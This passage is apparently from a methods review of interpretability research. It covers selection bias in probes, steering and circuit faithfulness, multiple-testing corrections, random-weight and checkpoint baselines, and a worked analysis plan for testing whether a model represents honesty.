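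The names still helped predict activations. Chen cut new snippets at random places in ordinary text and had a commercial model predict the activations of 49 features from their names. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations with the right names, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. For 44 of the 49 features, it scored lower on the new snippets than on the stored ones. The new snippets also differed in length and content, so the position of the peak may not explain the whole drop.

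### Tuning a steering vector

Researchers who steer a model with a vector α**v** have to search for a good strength α, because too small a value has no effect and too large a value makes the text incoherent. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) first scores each combination of two layers and five strengths on five questions. It picks the combination whose text shows the desired trait most strongly while remaining coherent, then searches nearby strengths in smaller steps.

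A search like this needs separate questions for the final score. Suppose trait scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale (an invented figure). An average over five questions then has a standard error of about 9 points. If all ten combinations were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 14 points too high on average. The combinations share the same questions, so a correlation of 0.5 between their errors is more realistic, and it would reduce the excess to about 10 points.

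The search can also make comparisons unfair. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) tries 20 strengths for each feature, from 100 to 575, on 20 instructions. Comparing the best of those 20 scores with the single score of an ordinary prompt would favor steering, because it would have had 20 attempts.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) studies flattery and avoids most of this problem by tuning α on half the questions and testing on the rest. Between 85% and 88% of its test questions were not used in the tuning. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much skipping such a split inflates the results of steering studies.

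The closest evidence comes from software that rewrites a model's prompt and keeps the changes that raise the model's score. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), one rewrite raised the score on the selection questions from 0.620 to 0.776 but lowered the score on new questions by 3.22 points out of 100. On a set of mathematics problems, two such programs raised the selection score by 5 to 6 points and accuracy on new problems by 7.6 and 3.6 points. Selection scores can therefore be badly misleading or about right, and telling which requires testing on new questions.

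The choice of setting still matters when the data are separate. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tests whether a model can locate a vector that researchers have added to its activations. At one fixed setting, the model answered correctly 38% of the time and a probe 83% of the time, which suggests that the model's activations contained information missing from its answers. At the setting where the model did best, it was correct 90% of the time. The researchers disclose that they chose the fixed setting after seeing a wider sweep. The 38% and 90% figures may both be accurate, but a reader shown only one would get a very different impression of the model than a reader shown only the other.

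### Finding a circuit and measuring its faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly performs a task. To check a circuit, researchers disable or replace everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

where m might be the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, and m_none is its value with every component disabled. Many search methods keep the connections that matter most for m on a set of prompts. Measuring faithfulness on those same prompts rewards the circuit for whatever is peculiar to them.

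Selecting by a threshold adds another source of bias. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses faithfulness both to find circuits and to evaluate them, and chooses the smallest circuit that reaches 85%. As with voxels at the edge of a brain region, a circuit whose true faithfulness is slightly below 85% can pass if noise raises its score, and the search stops at the first circuit that passes. The chosen circuit would probably be a little less faithful on new prompts.

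Some studies use separate data to find a circuit and to evaluate it. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses 500 examples for each. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also tests each circuit on differently worded versions of its task. Even on test data with the original wording, 17 of the 59 circuits found by one popular search method had a faithfulness below 0.3, and four were no better than disabling the whole network. Reporting only the successful circuits would hide these failures.

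High faithfulness may also be the wrong criterion for selecting circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size and checked how well each performed the task on separate prompts. In one setting, when the more faithful circuit performed worse, it did so by an average of 11.75 percentage points. That average excludes pairs in which the more faithful circuit performed better, so the average loss from selecting by faithfulness would be smaller across all pairs.

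Researchers also choose between methods, and testing on new prompts can't correct for that choice. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran thousands of defensible analyses of one model on one task and reduced each to a short claim about the circuit. Pairs of analyses disagreed 73% of the time. The most common claim, from 41% of the analyses, was that the circuit consisted of many components in the early layers, while 28% identified a few components in the late layers. Someone who tried several analyses and published the neatest one could report a faithful circuit in either the early or the late layers.

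### No count of how often it happens

Nobody appears to have published a survey of test-set selection in interpretability like the 2009 review that found double dipping in 42% of fMRI papers. The nearest large survey is in genomics. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) used a language model to classify 3,575 genomics papers that applied interpretability methods. Most reported one to three cases in which the method agreed with known biology, and they typically did not disclose whether the researchers had examined other cases. The researchers could therefore have selected the cases that agreed, but the survey doesn't show how often they did.

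A survey of published papers would miss any control that researchers applied but did not describe. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), which audits how five papers report one measurement choice, points out this limit of reading methods sections.

### Splitting the data, once or repeatedly

Some studies already select features on one part of their data and test them on another. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) ranks features on development data and retests the top-ranked ones on an independent set. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) splits 1,200 text sequences, using 60% to train a sparse autoencoder, 20% to select features and 20% to evaluate them.

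A split protects only the choices made before looking at the test set. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of equalising the strength of interventions on features. After several exploratory comparisons, they fixed their analysis and repeated one comparison on 304 new inputs, where the same method did clearly better. They had already chosen the model and group of features, so the new inputs confirm the result only for that combination.

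Nested cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. With five folds, a researcher sets one aside and uses ordinary cross-validation within the other four to choose a layer. The researcher then trains a probe for that layer on all four and scores it once on the fold set aside. The researcher repeats this for each fold and averages the five scores. For 32 layers, this means training 640 probes to choose layers and five more for the final scores, which takes little compute once the activations are stored.

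Repeating the train-test split doesn't remove selection bias unless each repeat chooses the layer using only its training data. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy at the peak layer, averaged over five random splits. Averaging reduces the noise, but if the same five test sets were used to pick the peak layer, the score is still too high.

The nested average measures the whole procedure of searching and training, and the search may select different layers in different folds. The average can therefore support the claim that falsehood is decodable somewhere in the network, but not that layer 18 is special. It also relies on examples in different folds being independent. Paraphrases of the same statement therefore belong in the same fold, just as Acharya and colleagues kept every example of a word together. The five training sets overlap, so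 the five scores are not independent and their spread tends to understate the uncertainty.

### Correcting for the number of tests

Another approach keeps all the data together but requires stronger evidence for the best-scoring feature. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 16,384 features, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.000003, and a feature must score about 66% on 200 statements to meet it. A feature that wins by chance typically scores 64%, so it fails. The correction is valid however the features are correlated, but it misses many real effects when the features overlap heavily.

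The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one for which

p_(i) ≤ i·q / K,

and accepts that result and all those before it. On average, no more than a share q of the accepted results will be false, provided the tests are independent or positively dependent in certain ways. When Jeon and colleagues compared pretrained networks with untrained ones after fine-tuning, nine of 30 differences looked significant individually, and five remained after this correction.

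Researchers can also shuffle the labels, repeat the entire search and record the best score, perhaps 1,000 times. The best score with the real labels then has to beat the best scores with shuffled labels. This method automatically accounts for correlations between layers, and needs only the assumption that the labels would be interchangeable if the network carried no information about them. It resembles the simulation that Makin and Orban de Xivry advise reviewers to request when they suspect circular analysis.

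Shuffling separately for each layer still leaves many tests to correct for. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compares each layer's probe with 200 shuffled versions, and from layer 16 onwards the real probe beats all of them. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction across more than ten layers. Chance is still unlikely to explain the result, because accuracy stays between 83% and 87% from layer 36 to layer 76.

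*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes a method called knockoffs for selecting features from dictionaries of 32,000, where about 1,600 would pass an uncorrected 5% test by chance. For each feature, the researcher generates a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the label, then keeps only the features that clearly outperform their copies. Making valid copies requires knowing the features' joint distribution, which researchers have to estimate in practice, although the paper claims a guarantee that holds whatever the distribution. The estimate may be poor because sparse features are zero most of the time.

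All these corrections help to decide which effects exist, but they don't reduce the best feature's inflated score. A feature that passes still needs new data for an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, as the significant voxels in the "voodoo" debate did.

### Selective inference and data thinning

Selective inference adjusts the test for the way the winner was chosen. Suppose the scores of several layers are independent and normally distributed with a known standard error of 3.5 points. The best layer scores x₁ and the runner-up x₂. The best layer would not have won with a score below x₂, so its p-value should consider only scores above that:

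p = P(X ≥ x₁) / P(X ≥ x₂),

where X is the score of a probe at chance. If the best layer scores 58%, the ordinary p-value is about 0.01. With a runner-up at 57%, the corrected value is about 0.50, so the win provides no evidence. With a runner-up at 51%, it is about 0.03.

This approach uses every example for both steps, but it requires an exact description of the selection rule and the noise, including any correlation between layers. A researcher who picked a promising layer after looking through some plots can't describe the selection rule precisely enough to use this approach.

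Data thinning divides each measurement into two parts instead of dividing the examples. If a measurement X has normal noise with a known variance σ², a researcher can generate new noise W with the same variance, select using X + W and test using X − W. The covariance of the two parts is

Var(X) − Var(W) = σ² − σ² = 0,

and because both are normal, they are independent. Each part is noisier than X, which is the price of the split. If the researcher has the wrong value for σ², the covariance is no longer zero and some of the circularity returns. Versions exist for other kinds of noise, such as Poisson counts, but each depends on having the right noise model.

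Thinning is most useful when researchers can't get or set aside separate examples, for instance when they want to group a set of examples and then test whether those groups differ. It suits brain recordings better than activations, because the uncertainty in a probe's score comes mostly from which texts the researchers happened to use rather than from noise in the activations.

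## Comparison models that set the baseline

A held-out accuracy of 80% shows that a probe can predict a concept from a network's activations. To learn where that information came from, researchers need to run the same analysis on a second network that lacks the factor they want to credit. If they want to credit training, the second network should be untrained. If they claim that the concept would have formed without training on labels for the concept, the second network should be trained the same way but without those labels. A control task instead keeps the same network and changes the probe's labels.

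### Random weights

The easiest baseline to run is a network with random weights. In the "dead salmons" paper, Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews to an untrained copy of BERT, an early language model, and averaged the activations over the words in each sentence. A simple probe then predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative more accurately than chance. They also found layers in which some component of the activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. These correlations are weaker evidence than the probe's accuracy, which was cross-validated, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests and do not expect the correlations to survive a correction.

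To replace chance as the standard, they propose analysing B random copies of the network in the same way as the trained one and calculating

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

They tried this with 20 random copies and 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than chance, but none differed significantly from the random copies, although the gap was widening in the later layers. When they probed for parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random copies. A third test used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that the network looks up for each token) and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings already contained some geographic information, with an R² of about 0.12, but the trained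 network's final layers predicted location clearly better than the randomised ones.

The sentiment experiment shows that chance is too low a baseline for this task, but training may still have taught BERT something about sentiment. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer is significant at the 5% level only if it beats every copy. If one copy does at least as well as the layer, the p-value rises to 0.095. After correcting for BERT's 12 layers, no layer could reach significance with fewer than 239 copies.

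### What an untrained network keeps

An untrained network can probably support a sentiment probe because it preserves which words a sentence contains. Suppose the network gives each word v in its vocabulary a random vector **e**_v, and v occurs c_v times in a text of n words. The probe's score on the averaged vectors, leaving out its offset, is

**w**·(1/n) Σ c_v **e**_v = (1/n) Σ c_v (**w**·**e**_v).

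The probe therefore gives each word a weight, **w**·**e**_v, and adds up the weights of the words in the text. Training can make the weight of "awful" negative and that of "superb" positive. The probe can't set every weight independently, because **w** has only 768 numbers and the vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, but it can act as a rough word-counting classifier. Later random layers change the vectors but don't remove all the information about which words went in.

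The same reasoning applies to other concepts. If a random layer computes **h** = **Wx** and **W** is invertible, then for any readout **u** of the input,

**u**·**x** = (**W**^(−T)**u**)·**h**.

A linear probe can therefore decode from **h** exactly what it could decode from **x**. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, so the match is only approximate, but a wide random layer may lose little information. A successful probe on a random network correctly shows that the concept is decodable, but it would be a mistake to attribute this to training or to conclude that the network computed the concept.

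Training can discard details that don't help with the task, so a probe on an untrained copy may match or beat a probe on the trained network, even for a concept that the trained network uses. A tie between the two undermines the claim that training made the concept easier to decode, but it doesn't show that the trained network ignores the concept. Researchers would have to test that by changing the activations.

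Researchers can also choose what to randomise. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the later layers, as in the geography test, shows what those layers add, while resetting a single block shows what that block adds. Méloux and colleagues also list random rotations of the activations **h**. A rotation **Q** can't serve as a baseline for an ordinary linear probe, because (**Qw**)·(**Qh**) = **w**·**h**, so the probe can recover its old score by rotating its weights **w** in the same way. Rotation is more useful for testing claims about individual neurons, since it mixes their activations.

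Some analyses separate trained and random networks well. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in small groups of a language model's raw dimensions and repeats the search on one randomly initialised copy of each of three models:

| Model | Trained score (AUC) | Random score (AUC) | Features scoring at least 0.75 in the random copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
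| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The paper attributes the random models' scores above 0.5 to similarities between input embeddings that persist through the random layers. Mistral scores 0.844, which is 0.344 above chance but only 0.165 above its random copy, so using chance as the baseline would make the effect of training look about twice as large.

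### Features and circuits in random networks

Sparse autoencoders have fared worse against a randomised baseline. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a language model describe them, and tested whether the descriptions could be used to identify the words that activated each feature. In many settings, features from randomised models scored about as well as features from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the largest.

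A control version that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared scored near chance. Random networks therefore need consistent word vectors to produce features that a language model can describe. One easily described feature from an untrained Pythia-6.9B detected only the word "trainers", activating whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes.

Heap and colleagues measured this difference using the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is low when a feature responds to only one or two tokens. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks, but in random networks it was generally lower and did not show the same rise. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions. The researchers call the entropy measure preliminary, and they don't claim that autoencoders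 learn nothing from trained networks. Their result shows that a good average description score can't establish that features reflect learned computation.

Another version of this test leaves the language model unchanged and randomises part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze at random values either the directions that features write to or the patterns that activate them, and trained the rest. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. In the paper's main comparison, these baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on how well descriptions fit the features (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

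The soft-frozen version is much less random than its name suggests, because training can still change its features a great deal. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a direction learned in training. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 is large. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed one side of the autoencoder completely, the gaps were larger. The share of variance reconstructed fell from 0.85 to about 0.6, compared with 0.79 for the soft-frozen version, and fact-editing scores fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6.

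Even the completely fixed versions did almost as well as the trained autoencoder at predicting concepts from a single feature. With random output directions, accuracy was 0.70, the same as for the fully trained autoencoder in that setting. The test picks the best-matching feature from a dictionary of 73,728, so some features will correlate with a concept by chance. These results cast doubt on the scores used to evaluate autoencoders, but they are little evidence about whether the language model learned the concept.

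Tests that intervene on a network can also succeed when its weights are random. In one such test, researchers propose an algorithm, learn a map between its variables and the network's activations, and swap activations between inputs to see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports over 80% accuracy on this test in randomly initialised networks when the map can be nonlinear. It also reports near-perfect maps for the Mary-and-John task in random Pythia models. A flexible enough map can supply the algorithm itself, much as a flexible probe can learn a concept from its labels.

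A circuit found in a random network is not a false discovery if the network really computes the behaviour that the circuit reproduces. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found multiple explanations in random networks that happened to compute a logic gate without training. They also trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and found 85 circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 valid interpretations per circuit. A perfect circuit therefore can't show that training built the mechanism, or that the circuit is the only valid explanation of the behaviour.

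### Checkpoints during training

A random network differs from the finished one in everything that training changed. Checkpoints, copies of a network saved during training, allow a narrower comparison. In the 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in *The Gradient*, Naomi Saphra urges researchers to repeat their analysis on several checkpoints, because they can learn little from a finished network about how it developed.

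Saphra gives an example from her own work, in which her coauthors found that text classifiers fine-tuned from different random seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that some training runs were trapped in the worse cluster, but those runs might have just been slower. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training continued, while some others moved to the better cluster. The finished models alone would not have been enough to distinguish the two explanations.

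For a supervised concept, researchers can check whether it appeared before or after the network was trained on the labels. Suppose developers pretrain a language model and then fine-tune it on statements labelled true or false. If a probe for falsehood scores 0.90 on the last checkpoint before fine-tuning and 0.96 afterwards, the fine-tuning labels can't have created most of what the probe detects. If the score stays at 0.65 throughout pretraining and rises to 0.96 within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, the labels are the likely cause, though the different kind of text used in fine-tuning could also explain the rise.

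Researchers should train a new probe at each checkpoint. A probe trained on the finished network might fail on an earlier checkpoint because the concept's direction has moved, making the concept seem to appear later than it did. Researchers should also be careful about treating an early checkpoint as free of labels. Pretraining text includes quizzes and fact-checking articles, so a language model may have been trained on many true/false labels before its developers added any.

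Checkpoints help much less when an auxiliary loss has been active from the first step, because the only checkpoint from before the network was trained on the labels is the random initialization. Plotting the probe's accuracy beside the auxiliary head's doesn't help either, since the head is also a probe and the two will rise together. Saphra accepts that watching training can't settle every question and that causal claims need interventions. For a claim about emergence, the intervention is to train the network differently.

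### Networks trained without the label

Training a model without the labels tests the emergence claim directly. Balogh and Jelasity did this in a chess experiment, training matching models with and without a board-reading head. Both networks should have the same architecture, main training data and number of steps, and researchers should train several of each, because one pair can differ by chance. The simplest way to remove the labels is to drop the auxiliary loss, but this also removes its gradients, which might affect the network whatever the labels mean. A third network trained on shuffled labels would keep the extra loss without the information, though it may use some of its capacity to memorise those labels.

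Training without the labels can also make the network worse at its main task, as it did for KataGo without its ownership and score targets. A concept might then be harder to decode only because the whole network is weaker. Comparing networks that perform similarly on the main task reduces this problem, as in the test that came out of the grid-cell dispute.

Other labels may also carry the same information. Suppose developers remove the true/false labels but still train the model to predict how helpful human raters found each answer. Raters tend to score false answers lower. If the helpfulness head is right 95% of the time and its labels match the truth 85% of the time, the earlier bound for correlated concepts guarantees that a probe can reach at least 0.95 + 0.85 − 1, or 80%, accuracy. The probe's success would then be weak evidence of emergence, even though the model was trained without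 true/false labels. Researchers can measure how well each remaining label predicts the concept, then retrain without the strongest predictors.

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, removed training examples instead of labels. They trained image classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and probed them for two concepts: "snake" and a visual pattern with fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. They used a data-attribution method to estimate how much each training image had contributed to the probe's predictions. They then removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images for each concept, retrained the classifiers from scratch and trained new probes. Probe accuracy did not change for either concept.

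Konz and colleagues conclude that a concept depends on many examples rather than a few special ones. Their result supports that conclusion better than it supports emergence. The network learned to name 17 classes of snake, and the researchers do not report how many labelled snake images remained after the removal. The probes also kept their original training images, including the snakes. The visual pattern is closer to an unsupervised concept, because ImageNet has no label for it, but the researchers tested it on only 20 images. At 80% accuracy, a score from 20 images has a standard error of about 9 points, so a moderate drop could easily go unnoticed.

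A stronger version of the snake experiment would remove all 17 classes from the training labels. Keeping the photographs, perhaps for a separate unlabelled objective, would show whether the network needs the labels. Deleting the photographs too would show whether it needs snake images at all.

### Substitutes for large models

Retraining is practical for a chess model with 86 million parameters, but few organisations could pretrain a frontier language model a second time to test one concept. When the labels enter late in training, researchers can instead copy the last checkpoint before the labels and continue training both copies on the same text, with the labels in only one. This requires two short runs instead of two full ones. The comparison measures what the labels added from that point on, so it can't correct for similar labels earlier in training.

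Researchers can also train pairs of small models on different text. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of people's brain responses to language, trained small models on either simple stories or computer code. Both kinds of model went through the same training and evaluation, so the paper treats this as its main comparison of content. It separately uses random-weight models to check whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, tokenization, and fitted readout.

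Changing the whole body of text is a much larger intervention than removing one set of labels, but researchers could use the same design for labels. Extending the result to larger models is difficult. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* limits its statistical conclusions to repeated training runs of its own design. If a concept forms without labels in several small models, a larger model trained in a similar way probably forms it too, but if it doesn't form in the small models, they may have lacked the capacity. Repeating the comparison at three or four sizes would show whether the effect of the labels shrinks as models grow.

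### Dividing a score among its sources

Researchers can use all these comparisons to divide a probe's score into parts. Suppose they train the same kind of probe for falsehood on three networks and test each probe on the same balanced set of statements. The scores in this example are invented.

| Network | Probe accuracy | Gain over the row below | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the true/false labels | 0.96 | 0.25 | The labels |
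| Trained without them | 0.71 | 0.07 | Ordinary training |
| Random weights | 0.64 | 0.14 | Architecture and input |
| None (guessing) | 0.50 | | |

Someone who saw only the probe's score of 0.96 might conclude that the network had discovered falsehood. On these figures, the labels account for more than half of the 0.46 by which the probe beats chance. Ordinary training accounts for 0.07, or about 15%, and the emergence claim rests on that gain because even the untrained network reaches 0.64.

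The 0.07 gain may be partly noise. With 400 test statements, each of the two accuracies has a standard error of about 0.02. If their errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.03. Testing both networks on the same statements usually reduces this error, but variation between training runs adds uncertainty. Researchers would want several networks in each row before drawing firm conclusions from such a small gain.

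The subtraction also depends on the order of the rows. It measures the effect of the labels in a network that already has ordinary training, and the effect of ordinary training in a network without the labels. Suppose a fourth network, trained on the labels alone, scored 0.93. Starting from random weights, the labels would then add 0.29 and ordinary training another 0.03. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the two kinds of training overlap. Their separate gains over random weights total 0.36, while their combined gain is 0.32. Averaging the two orders gives 0.27 for the labels and 0.05 for ordinary training, but the average is a convention for dividing the overlap.

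Accuracy also may not be the right scale, because it can't exceed 1 and the last few points are often the hardest to gain. On a log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), the labels account for 72% of the distance from chance instead of 54%, and ordinary training for 10% instead of 15%. The three contributions rank in the same order on both scales here, so their order is a better basis for a conclusion than the exact percentages.

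Finally, the probe's settings should suit each network equally well. Activations from random and trained networks can differ greatly in size, so the same penalty on large probe weights may restrict one probe more than the other. Researchers should tune that penalty and choose the layer separately for each network, using data that is kept out of the final score.

The difference between a probe's scores on two test sets can be misleading, because the best possible score may also differ. Garg trained networks to combine the results of several scientific studies and probed them for the total precision of those studies. When the data changed, the best R² possible from the input fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The probe covered 78% of the range between the floor and the best possible score before the change and 82% after it, so the lower R² was not evidence of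 a worse representation.

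## An analysis plan for claims about internal concepts

Suppose developers fine-tune a chat model on 20,000 questions and answers. Raters have labelled each answer "honest" if it agrees with a reference answer and "dishonest" if it doesn't, and the model learns to output the right label. A linear probe at layer 20 then separates the two kinds of answer with 96% accuracy on new questions, and the developers announce that the model "represents honesty". Training made the probe's success nearly certain, so the result supports a much weaker claim than most readers would take from the announcement. To find out what else is true of the model, researchers need to write an analysis plan before they see the results.

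### Choose the claim first

The claim that a model "represents honesty" could be about decodability, emergence, use or meaning. Before seeing the results, researchers should write down which of these they are claiming, and for which model, layers and kind of text. Otherwise they can pick whichever claim fits the results.

They also need a definition of the concept that doesn't depend on the labels. For example, they might count an answer as honest if it agrees with what the model answers when nothing in the prompt gives it a reason to deceive. The raters' labels instead record whether the answer is correct, so an honest mistake is labeled dishonest and a lie that happens to be true is labeled honest.

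### Record where the concept entered

The next step is to list every place where the concept, or something correlated with it, could have reached the model, the probe or whoever judges the results.

| Place | What entered in the honesty example |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Fact-checks, court reports, novels about liars |
| Earlier chat training | Helpfulness ratings, which tend to be lower for false answers |
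| Honesty fine-tuning | 20,000 labels for correctness, under the name "honesty" |
| The probe's labels | New answers, marked by the same raters with the same reference answers |
| The probe's prompts | Instructions to answer truthfully, which appear in only one group |
| The judge | A language model that scores behaviour using the same reference answers |

For each row, researchers should note how many examples there were, who labelled them and how well the labels fit the definition. They can estimate the fit by applying the definition themselves to a few hundred examples. They should also list any behaviour that training rewarded, because that affects the tests of use below.

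The judge's dependence on the reference answers is easy to overlook. Suppose 5% of those answers are wrong. The raters will have marked some correct answers as dishonest, the model and the probe may have learned to do the same, and the judge will agree with them. Their agreement will look like independent confirmation even though it all comes from the same faulty list. A second group of raters who work from the definition alone would expose the problem.

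A concept can also enter a model through parts taken from an earlier one. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them for the tense of the main verb. In one type of network, the probe scored 82.5% when training started from pretrained word vectors and 61.4% when it started from random ones. About two-thirds of the margin over guessing therefore seems to have come from the word vectors, not the sentence task. The network with random vectors was also worse at the sentence task, which may explain part of the difference.

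Outsiders can't fill in the training rows for most commercial chat models because the developers haven't published the data. In that case, it is sensible to enter "unknown" and assume that training included the concept. Researchers then can't claim that the concept emerged, but they can still test whether it is decodable, what the direction means and whether the model uses it.

### Choose a comparison that could prove the claim false

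Before running a test, researchers should predict its result if the claim is true and if it is false. If the predictions match, the researchers need a different test. For example, testing the probe on a fresh batch of labelled answers can't show whether the concept emerged, because the probe would score about 96% either way.

For a claim of emergence, the easiest useful comparison is a new probe trained on the checkpoint that the developers saved just before the honesty fine-tuning, though the earlier helpfulness ratings could still explain a high score. For a claim of decodability, the probe has to score higher than the baselines already described (control tasks, word-counting classifiers and untrained networks).

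A claim about meaning, such as that a probe detects honesty rather than correctness, requires examples of honest answers that are wrong and dishonest answers that are correct. Researchers can collect honest mistakes by finding questions that the model answers wrongly in the same way under ten neutral phrasings. They can then tell the model to mislead people about those topics and keep the lies that happen to be correct. A probe that detects correctness will flag the mistakes but not these lies, while one that detects honesty will do the opposite. Some of the honest mistakes should come from prompts with the same instruction to mislead, where the model ignored it. Otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting the instruction.

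### Test whether the model uses the concept

Labels can guarantee that a probe will find a concept, but not that the model uses it. In the chess experiment by Balogh and Jelasity, training a model to report the board made the board much easier to read but barely changed the quality of the model's moves. A supervised concept can therefore pass or fail a test of whether the model uses it.

Ravichander and colleagues showed that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the information it finds helps a network with its task. They trained one set of networks on only the 69,652 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task, and trained matching networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. In the type of network with the highest scores for tense, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed-tense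 training. The control was slightly imperfect, because the automatic tense labels agreed with the established ones only 89% of the time. But the result was the same in an artificial task, where networks retained information about a letter inserted at random. Smaller networks retained less of it, so spare capacity may be part of the reason.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested more directly whether BERT uses a property, by removing the property from its activations and measuring how well BERT then predicted words. The method trained a linear classifier for the property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated both steps on what remained until no classifier beat always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point.

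A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing information about named entities, such as people and places, lowered it to 83.1%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 92.6%. BERT therefore seemed to use the information about named entities but not about phrase boundaries, although a probe could read both.

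In that experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect is small, but it suggests that BERT does use phrase boundaries when it has to guess a word from context. A claim that a model uses a concept should therefore name the task.

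The method also removes a lot. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests and compared the original method with one based on class averages. The intact model scored 94.1%.

| Property removed | Method | Projections | Accuracy without the property | Accuracy after random projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
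| Grammatical relations | Repeated classifiers | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical relations | Class averages | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | Repeated classifiers | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Detailed parts of speech | Class averages | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | Repeated classifiers | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Broad parts of speech | Class averages | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

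In two of the three cases with repeated classifiers, removing random directions did more damage than removing the directions the classifiers found. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 765 random directions destroys nearly all the information in them. These two results therefore don't show whether BERT uses grammar.

For a concept with two classes, the newer method uses the formula given earlier for deleting a probe's direction, but deletes the difference between the class averages instead:

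**d** = **μ**_honest − **μ**_dishonest.

After removal, the difference between the two averages is **d** − (**d**·**d** / ‖**d**‖²) **d**, which is zero, so no linear readout can give the two groups different average scores on those examples. A nonlinear readout may still tell them apart. A few unusual examples can distort the averages and point **d** in the wrong direction.

A control that deletes random directions is easy to pass because it removes so little. In 768 dimensions, a random direction accounts for on average 1/768 of a vector's squared length, so deleting 12 or even 45 such directions has little effect. A stricter control would delete directions for unrelated concepts, such as formality, and change the activations by the same amount as the method being tested.

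As another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back and retrained the output layer. If the damage came from losing the property, performance should recover. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the test, performance reached about 96.8% with class averages for all three properties. That is higher than the intact model's 94.1%, but labels and retraining also help an undamaged model, by 3 to 4 points in the original study. Full recovery would therefore be about 97% or 98%, so performance recovered almost completely.

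*Changing the concept instead.* Researchers can also move an activation to a chosen probe score t:

**h̃** = **h** + ((t − **h**·**w**) / ‖**w**‖²) **w**.

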